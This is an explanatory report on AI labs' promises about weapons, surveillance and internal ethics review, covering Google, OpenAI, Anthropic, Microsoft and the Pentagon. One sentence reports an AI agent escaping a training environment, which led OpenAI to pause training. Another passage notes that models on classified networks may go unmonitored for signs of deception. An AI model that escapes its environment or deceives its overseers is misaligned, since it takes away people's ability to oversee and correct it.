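Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves open where that first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is nearly true as things stand, because a limit doesn't stop anyone if it has no number and nobody to judge whether labs have obeyed it. But negotiation could fill these gaps, and an inspector could measure a perplexity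 score, unlike a rival's chance of reaching AGI within two years.

The proposal returns to the worry behind the stop-and-assist clause more than to the promise itself. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing with a rival and help it without asking for anything in return, but in 2026 it asks all the leading labs to accept the same restraint, arguing that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. This is probably more realistic, since a company with investors is more likely to stop if its competitors stop too. It is also a weaker commitment, because OpenAI has no obligation under it until the others agree, and the two principles don't require any lab to help another.

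OpenAI has shown that it can pause work on its own. According to Altman and Brockman, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. They wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

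## Bans on weapons and surveillance once governments became customers

In 2018 Google gave up a military contract after its staff protested, then published a ban on building AI for weapons. Its staff protested again in 2026, but Google signed a much broader military agreement. By then governments had become important customers for AI, and the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

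### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to find vehicles, people and other objects in the footage and flag them for a person to examine. Google joined as a subcontractor that autumn, and most of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. Google said the software was for non-offensive purposes. Objectors thought the distinction between offensive and non-offensive uses was weak, because the same analysis could help the military choose targets.

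Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the project, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only several resignations. At the start of June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, so it completed the work it had agreed to do and gave up only a possible renewal.

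Maven was a small contract for a company of Google's size, so the decision is weak evidence that Google would keep a promise when doing so meant giving up a lot of money. Google's withdrawal that October from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract is better evidence, but it might well have lost the bid anyway. Google said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

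The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. The software company Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2026 its Maven toolkit included Anthropic's model Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### The AI Principles of June 2018

AP reported that Google published its AI Principles days after confirming it would leave Maven. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. The principles began with seven aims: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit the other six. Google then listed four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI, each with a qualification.

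| What Google would not pursue | Words that left room |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google could proceed if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" |
| Weapons and similar technologies | Only if their "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury |
| Surveillance | Only if it violated "internationally accepted norms" |
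| Technologies that contravene international law and human rights | Only if this was their "purpose", and only for "widely accepted" principles |

Google also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

Peter Asaro of the New School, who had helped write an academics' letter against Google's military work, thought the pledge on weapons was "really strong" but was less happy with the wording on surveillance. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked in an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. Countries differ widely on what the police and intelligence services may do, so Google could probably have cited a norm that allowed most contracts.

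Even the ban on weapons was narrower than it looked. Google could have argued that it allowed Maven itself, because the principal purpose of software that labels objects in video is not to cause injury. The seventh aim made such arguments easier because it required reviewers to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a specific customer. Cloud services and language models are both highly general-purpose.

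The word "implementation" made the ban most demanding because it covered what customers did with a technology. Under a strict reading, Google couldn't supply a general-purpose model to a customer that mainly used it to select people to attack. To comply, Google would have needed some knowledge of how customers used its products and some power to stop prohibited uses.

### Surveillance contracts in Israel

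Google gave up some of its power to cut off customers while its ban on surveillance was still in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government. If Google had found the defence ministry using its tools for surveillance that violated international norms, it would have had to break either its principles or the contract.

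Google has said that its work with Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence. But training materials that leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools to detect faces, track objects and analyse sentiment. Breese also cites reports that the ministry used such tools to identify and watch Palestinians. Google's statement could still be true, because a company can sell a product without directing it at every use the customer finds.

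Further documents, leaked in October 2025, indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to tip off Israel with a secret code if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data.

Microsoft had promised less than Google. It never promised to stay out of weapons, and in October 2018 its president, Brad Smith, said it would keep supplying the American military. That December it published six principles for facial recognition, covering fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. In 2020 it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police forces until there was a national law on the subject.

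In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, and in September it switched off some of the storage and AI services the unit used but kept its other work for the Israeli military. It said it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which its ordinary terms of service forbid.

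This is one of the clearest cases of a large technology company enforcing a limit against a military customer. Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the problem, and the unit could move its data elsewhere. But Microsoft's terms of service allowed it to act, whereas Google had signed away much of its freedom to do so. For a customer like this, an enforceable contract clause mattered more than a published principle.

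### What Google changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced a revision of the AI Principles. It removed the whole list of areas that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance, and replaced the seven aims with three broader headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

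Hassabis and Manyika justified the change by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, suspected another motive. In an April 2025 interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he admitted he had no inside information. Donald Trump had returned to office two weeks before the revision, which fits Hinton's explanation and Google's own about equally well.

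In its 2018 principles, Google promised not to build weapons or surveillance technologies that met its definitions, however large the benefits. Since 2025 it has weighed benefits against harms in those cases too, so the promise has changed in substance for the uses that had worried its staff. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. He is right that the 2018 text included this weighing, both in the aim of being socially beneficial and in the exclusion of technologies that cause overall harm, but the exclusions for weapons and surveillance had no such test.

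A more modest version of Hassabis's claim would be easier to defend. The old bans were qualified enough to allow a lot of military work, and the new text doesn't oblige Google to accept any. An internal review might reach the same decisions under either policy, and Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February 2026 suggests that it sometimes does. But in 2019 a manager who wanted to accept such a project would have had to explain why the ban didn't apply, whereas now the manager only has to estimate that the benefits are large enough.

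### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to do military work. It was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). But its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use". In late February Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a much shorter deadline, 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Turner lists three threats that came with it: canceling Anthropic's $200 million contract, designating the company a supply-chain risk, and using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The last two are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic's technology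 is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic indicated on the Thursday that it would keep its limits. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a status usually reserved for foreign companies that threaten national security, according to Federal News Network. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but later backed down. Anthropic could have lost many of its largest corporate customers if the order had stood.

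In early March Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government had punished the company for its speech. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google did not, but Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, and several of its researchers signed one as individuals. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation.

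Anthropic kept its limits, but the government's desire for its technology probably helped. In May, Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos despite the ban. The same refusal might have been much more dangerous for a lab with a weaker model.

### The agreements for classified networks

OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day of Anthropic's deadline. In its first years the company had banned using its models for "military and warfare", but it deleted those words from its usage policy in January 2024, as The Intercept noticed at the time. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to permit national-security work such as cybersecurity. Two years later it was supplying models to the Pentagon for classified use.

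Google's agreement followed in April. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work before the press reported the deal on 27 April. Google didn't announce the deal internally, and Turner, who had signed the letter, heard about it from a group chat shortly before midnight.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It added Oracle later that day. The companies would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks holding secret and more highly classified information, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Some of the eight had already signed contracts, and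 others were still working out the details. The Pentagon didn't say how much it was paying.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner hadn't wanted to work with the department the way the department wanted. He evidently meant Anthropic. Using several suppliers made sense for the Pentagon, since no army wants one supplier to be able to switch off a system it depends on. It also means the next company to refuse will have less effect, because the Pentagon can turn to seven others.

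### What the contract wording forbids

OpenAI has published the main restrictions in its contract. Google has not, so the wording of its agreement comes from press reports.

| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes", consistent with safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | "Will not be used to independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control |
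| Surveillance of Americans | Covered by the same "should not" sentence | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it |
| Safety settings | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps full control |
| Company's power to object | No right to veto lawful operational decisions | Can end the contract if the government breaches it |

Lawyers usually write "shall" or "will" to create a duty and "should" to give advice, so Turner considers Google's restrictions non-binding. A court might give them a little more weight because the sentence begins with "the parties agree", and a Pentagon official who ignored it might have to explain why. But Google would struggle to enforce a sentence about what the system is "not intended for" when another clause denies Google any control over lawful decisions.

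The wording is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of the sentence and may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the sentence doesn't discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person oversees it. The restriction covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect people in other countries, including most of Google DeepMind's staff in London. The government can also use the model to help select targets if it considers the human oversight appropriate.

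OpenAI's terms are firmer, though they forbid less than they appear to. The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the sentence doesn't forbid the use. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so the government's lawyers could argue that it refers to whatever the policy is at the time.

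OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but one with a good connection could receive instructions from a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's other safeguards would have to prevent that use.

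On 2 March, after the deal was announced, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance that covers the tracking of Americans with personal data the government buys from companies. Such purchases can avoid the need for a warrant. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. So a supplier could still get better terms after the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on its own. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms, but Google's reported terms are weaker, so either the Pentagon did not offer them to Google or Google did not insist on them.

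Google's managers told staff that the government would only have "API access", which normally means that a customer sends requests to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can check them for misuse. Turner thinks this description is misleading. The military wouldn't send classified questions to Google's ordinary data centres, so Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure government facility and can't see the requests. In that case, nobody with the right training may be checking the model's reasoning for signs of deception, which is one of researchers' main methods for detecting a model that is pursuing its own aims. The risk would then include misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by the Pentagon.

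### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees wanted roughly the same thing in 2018 and 2026, but the 2026 open letter had a little over 600 signatures, compared with thousands eight years earlier. Turner had also organised a private petition to Dean in late February, which about 250 people signed within a day or two.

Several things had changed besides the job market. Maven was a single contract that Google could let expire, and nobody in government threatened to ruin the company if it did. In 2026 staff were asking Google to refuse a customer that had just tried to seriously damage Anthropic. Most of Google's competitors were signing similar deals. It was also harder to object to particular uses, because the agreement covered nearly all of them and the military would keep the details secret.

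Turner had concluded early that Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen to a few stars. The plan was to persuade Dean, who helped lead Google's main AI project, to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. Whatever Dean said in private, he publicly supported Anthropic, and the New York Times reported in March that the brief he and others signed had increased some officials' fear that Google might back out of military work again. So the employees made Google a less attractive supplier for a while, but the Pentagon still wanted its technology and Google still wanted the deal.

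There were also fewer resignations. Turner left in June and published an account of the campaign on 15 July. Dean left in August, but no public information links his departure to the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October. She had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, and came to describe the job as "building the nice face of the devil". A senior manager had refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

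More people may have left for the same reasons without saying so. Google DeepMind's employment contracts had a clause forbidding staff from ever disparaging the company, and Liguori told Breese that being sued by Google was a more serious prospect than being fired. Liguori broke the clause publicly. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving.

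That was a real concession, and it will help outsiders learn what happens inside the lab. But Google gave up much less than it would have by refusing a Pentagon contract. Employees in 2026 could still win changes to how the company treated them, but they couldn't get it to turn away a major customer.

### The union drive in London

Some of the London staff have sought union recognition to turn their influence into a legal right. The figure most often quoted about their campaign, a 98% vote in favour, comes from a vote of employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), as CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) makes clear. The Next Web described it as a vote by workers at Google DeepMind's British offices, which could give the impression that nearly the whole workforce supported a union. The union's announcement doesn't give the number of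 voters, and Nolan reported in May that the staff in general had not voted.

If Google recognises the CWU and a second union, Unite, they will represent everyone in the bargaining unit, members or not. In May the CWU said the unit had more than 1,000 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the figure at 1,200 by December. The article appeared in a newsletter published by The Worker Agency, which is sympathetic to the campaign.

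The organisers want Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, to create an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want the American and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. The CWU has talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on important products such as Gemini.

According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered conciliation talks, and this offer opened a negotiation period of 20 working days that the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would soon vote and that the organisers hoped more than half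 would take part.

The main difficulty for the organisers is that they could win recognition and still have no legal right to negotiate about weapons. A Google DeepMind spokesperson, quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), said the company had declined a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". The company now argues that negotiations can't extend to which contracts or technologies people work on. Unite the Union requests bargaining on only those three subjects in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which gives the company's argument some support. They are the subjects the statutory procedure covers.

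Staff would still gain a protected organisation that could embarrass Google and perhaps call a strike, and Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires. Staff told Steinhorn that researchers like them are hard to replace and that the lab has had no layoffs in years. This puts them in a stronger position than most technology workers, but Google has shown that it will put up with a lot of protest to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

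### The case for supplying democratic governments

The best argument against the old bans is that elected governments, rather than technology companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a government, legislatures can cut its budget and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but hardly anyone can remove the head of a technology company, least of all the people its products are supposed to protect. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument in 2019 when employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with headsets. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

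The 2018 ban also applied to defenders and aggressors alike. A country resisting an invasion needs weapons that injure people, and Google would have refused to build them. An opponent might have its own AI, too. OpenAI gives this as its main reason for supplying the Pentagon, writing that potential adversaries are "increasingly integrating AI technologies into their systems". Better AI might help soldiers avoid killing civilians, for example by recognising a hospital that an analyst had missed. Since the Pentagon will buy AI from someone, it may be better for it to buy from companies with large safety teams.

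These are good reasons for a lab to work with democratic militaries, but weaker reasons for it to accept every lawful use. Anthropic was already on classified networks with its two limits in place, so a company can help defend a democracy without giving up all its conditions. Turner's proposed contract terms would have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis.

The argument from democratic control also requires that voters and courts can find out what the government is doing. Government lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful. Turner points out that a series of attacks on boats off Venezuela had killed more than 150 people, and that the Pentagon regarded the attacks as legal while independent experts thought some of its strikes might be war crimes. Surveillance law mostly dates from a time when the government had too few analysts to study everyone's data. AI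 removes that practical limit, and Congress hasn't replaced it with a legal one.

The same argument is harder to apply to Project Nimbus, since most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections. The argument also doesn't justify what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A democratic government is entitled to reject a supplier's conditions and buy from somebody else. Trying to wreck the supplier's other business is much harder to defend, and a company that signs under that threat isn't simply deferring to voters.

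### What Google could disclose

Google and its critics disagree partly about facts that Google could publish. The most useful of these are the exact restrictions in its Pentagon agreement, including any the press hasn't seen. OpenAI published its main clauses within a day of signing, so this wording can't be too sensitive to release. If Google's contract contains a "shall not" clause that journalists missed, Turner's main criticism would be much weaker.

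Google could also explain how it weighed the benefits and harms of an agreement whose uses it can't foresee. A short summary of the review would show whether Google estimated those harms, and whether it considered the government's promise to act lawfully enough to address them. Google could also say which safety settings it has changed at the government's request, and whether anyone with the right training monitors the models on classified networks.

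None of this would reveal how the military uses the technology. According to Turner, even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Turner proposed that the company and the government agree on a neutral auditor to check compliance. He also proposed that a company faced with a demand for "all lawful use" ask to see the legal memoranda behind the government's intended uses. The Pentagon would probably have refused, as Turner admits, but Google would then have known more about what the Pentagon was asking it to accept.

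Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner thinks signatories who stay at Google should either explain how the agreement is consistent with the pledge or say that they no longer hold to it. Hassabis and Legg could do either without the Pentagon's permission.

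## Ethics teams and internal review

AI companies usually apply their principles without the kind of public argument that Google's agreement with the Pentagon caused. They hire employees to read project plans, test models and tell product teams what to change. These employees know far more about a company's work than an outside panel can, but they also depend on the company for their pay and for access to its models. It is therefore unclear whether they could stop a product that their managers wanted to release.

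### DeepMind Ethics and Society

DeepMind opened its ethics research unit in October 2017, after 18 months of preparation according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said the unit would help technologists act ethically in their work and help the public foresee and influence AI's effects. The unit started with eight staff, and DeepMind planned to triple that number within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

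Six outside fellows advised the unit. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) named them as Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate expert Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. Manyika later joined Google, where he and Hassabis announced the end of the company's bans on weapons and surveillance work.

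The unit also wrote five principles with the fellows and other outsiders. Its research was to be socially beneficial, rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. DeepMind promised to attach no conditions to its research grants and not to influence the results. These were good rules for a research institute, especially one with a corporate owner, but they covered only the unit's own research. They didn't govern what DeepMind's engineers built or give the unit a say in it.

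Some people probably expected more of DeepMind Ethics & Society because they had heard about the ethics board that Google agreed to in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported, citing The Guardian, that the two were separate and that the board had first met in early 2016.

DeepMind Ethics and Society paid for outside research and public discussion. With the RSA, a British charity, it ran citizens' juries on when machines should make decisions about people. DeepMind's ethics researchers also wrote papers that others in the field still use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asked whose values an AI should follow when people disagree. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks, including false information and users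 trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human. They published the list a year before ChatGPT came out, on the same day that DeepMind described its large language model, Gopher. So the unit had some success in its first aim, getting ethics to technologists, at least as research.

DeepMind seems never to have announced that it was closing DeepMind Ethics and Society, so it is hard to say when the unit ended. In September 2022, senior staff published a long account of how the lab tried to act responsibly, which covered a review committee, internal toolkits and research papers but did not mention the unit. Most likely, DeepMind absorbed the people and the work into other teams and stopped using the name. That would not necessarily be a loss, since ethicists who sit near a project can influence it more easily than those in a separate unit. But it makes the 2017 promise hard to check, because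 nobody outside DeepMind can tell how many people still do the work.

### DeepMind's review committee and AlphaFold

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), whose first author now runs Google DeepMind, describes DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. The committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its members rotated and included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change or slow its work, or ask for outside advice.

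The committee applied DeepMind's Operating Principles, which contained six commitments and a list of four things the lab would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. That list closely matched the one Google later deleted.

AlphaFold is the best-documented case. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of small molecules that make up its chain. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. As DeepMind prepared for an international test of such programs in 2020, it realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem of predicting these shapes, and started to ask what could go wrong if it released the system.

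DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Its main worry was that people might use AlphaFold's predictions to cause harm, by accident or on purpose. The experts convinced DeepMind that AlphaFold wouldn't make this meaningfully easier, because someone who wanted to make a dangerous protein would still face many practical obstacles. They thought later systems would need a fresh assessment. Many argued strongly for free and wide access.

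The biologists also persuaded DeepMind to keep AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, which the company had considered leaving out, and to label the confidence level of each part prominently. A low score is useful to biologists because they can follow up with an experiment, and it sometimes indicates that part of a protein has no fixed shape.

The committee then endorsed several releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with the source code, and worked with a European public research institute to put the predictions in a free database. The database first covered every human protein and later grew to more than 200 million structures. The experts had also warned that a free tool might mostly help well-funded fields, so DeepMind offered direct help to groups working on neglected diseases such as Chagas disease. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

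This is DeepMind's own account of a success, but the details are specific enough to be convincing, particularly the admission that the company's first idea about uncertain predictions was wrong. The review improved the release, but it did not test whether the committee could stop anything, because the experts, the scientists and the management all wanted AlphaFold released, and DeepMind was not giving up a business by making it free.

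AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. By then Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs planned to make money from such predictions. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts, but it published the paper without the code and offered a website with a daily usage limit. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the senior staff behind the 2022 account, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Hundreds of scientists objected, and in November DeepMind released the code for academic use. DeepMind had consulted more widely than before but shared less, which suggests that the number of experts a lab consults is a poor measure of their influence.

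### How Google reviewed a project

Scale was a much larger problem for Google, because thousands of teams might use AI in a product. Jen Gennai, who had co-written the AI Principles, set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. That team made the first assessment. 9to5Google described two further levels of review, a group of senior specialists from across Alphabet and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. Google didn't name the members of any of them.

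Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes roughly how its process worked by 2022. A team building a model, dataset or feature could first talk to experts during office hours or have people test the product for unfair results. Before launch, it could request a review under the AI Principles. Reviewers then rated the risk by how badly people might suffer if the product failed and how they might suffer if it did not exist. Counting the harm of not having a product is reasonable for something like a flood warning, but it made the case for launching part of the risk rating.

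Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or recommendations, or refuse it. If a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision. Common conditions were to do more testing with people from varied backgrounds and to publish documents describing a model's limits. Google had more than 200 people working full-time on responsible AI that year.

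Google's published review counts are hard to interpret. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* (December 2018) reported that Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. In 2022 Google wrote of "thousands" of reviews since 2019. But its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says that reviews more than doubled in 2023, to more than 500. That implies only about 250 in 2022, and thousands would be hard to reach at that rate. Perhaps Google counted short consultations in one figure and full reviews in the other.

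More seriously, Google didn't say how many projects its reviewers refused. Without that figure, the number of reviews doesn't show whether reviewers refused many projects or none.

We do know of some refusals. In 2018 Google decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon was then selling such a product to American police forces, so Google probably gave up income. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination by race and sex. Google had also blocked new features for reading people's emotions. These are good examples of staff turning down business on principle. In each case, though, the product was one among many, and Google's main business didn't depend on it.

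Chatbots were different because Google's management thought the company's future depended on them. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Gennai's team had reviewed Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, and concluded that it wasn't ready and could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and warnings to users.

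On either account, the reviewers' objection didn't stop Bard. It may have affected the launch, since Google called Bard an experiment and gave access gradually. A company can reasonably let executives overrule a reviewer, as long as it records the reasons. But Google's executives had just decided that they urgently needed a chatbot, so they were poorly placed to judge whether to wait.

Reviewers can also miss important problems. Google described its 2023 discussion of AI-generated pictures of people as an example of weighing risks against benefits. Its staff worried that customers would misuse the technology for deepfakes and misinformation, and agreed to offer it with filters and strict testing. In February 2024 Google had to stop its Gemini app from making pictures of people, because Google's own adjustments to make the results diverse had produced Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms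 from the Second World War.

### The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also had an AI ethics research group, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was well known for showing that facial recognition worked better on white people than on Black people. In late 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models. They argued that the models used a lot of energy, learned prejudices from text that nobody had properly examined, and produced writing so fluent that readers could think the models understood it. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

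Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had decided this and why, and set conditions for staying. She said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women, criticising Google's diversity efforts and advising colleagues to stop working on them.

Gebru said that Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). She had offered to leave on certain terms at a later date, and Google ended her employment at once, citing her message to colleagues. Most people would call that a dismissal, even if it began with an ultimatum.

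Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, defended the decision about the paper. He wrote that the authors had submitted it for internal approval only a day before their deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google often approved papers at short notice and normally left journals and conferences to judge whether a paper had overlooked relevant research. An academic conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru.

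In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network after she had reportedly used a program to search old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about Gebru's firing. Companies usually dismiss people for taking private data, but Google was investigating someone who was collecting evidence about Google, and no outsider examined the case.

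The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. Croak acknowledged that there was a lot of conflict in the field and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" *Google overhauls ethical AI team* described the appointment as a response to the uproar over both departures.

The dispute was about a research paper, so it doesn't directly show whether ethics staff could stop a product. But a reviewer's warning about a product often rests on research, and Google's internal approval process had kept its employees' names off a paper that criticised an important technology. A junior colleague who had seen what happened to two managers would have thought hard before writing another critical paper. Google could have published the paper with a note saying it disagreed.

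### Microsoft's committee and its sales reviews

Microsoft divided the work among several bodies. In 2017 it set up Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers that advised senior management. In 2019 it added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes company rules and reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Staff must report a project to the office if the technology could deny someone an important service such as a loan, cause serious injury, or threaten human rights. This requirement is stricter than Google's arrangement in 2022, in which a team could request a review.

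Microsoft has said more than most companies about sales it gave up over ethical concerns. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, who helped lead Aether, told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that the company had cut off "significant sales" on Aether's advice and had written limits on use into other contracts. He didn't name the customers. A year later, Reuters reported, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described two sales the company had refused. A police force in California had wanted to run a face scan whenever officers stopped a driver. Microsoft refused because its software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men and would make more mistakes with women and minorities, who would then be held for questioning more often. It also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country with few political freedoms.

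Nobody outside Microsoft can check what these sales were worth, and both stories made the company look good. But Smith's reason related to a known fault in the product, which a useful review should find. He also said Microsoft had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, where it judged that the limited setting reduced the risk. So the reviewers apparently distinguished between uses of the same software.

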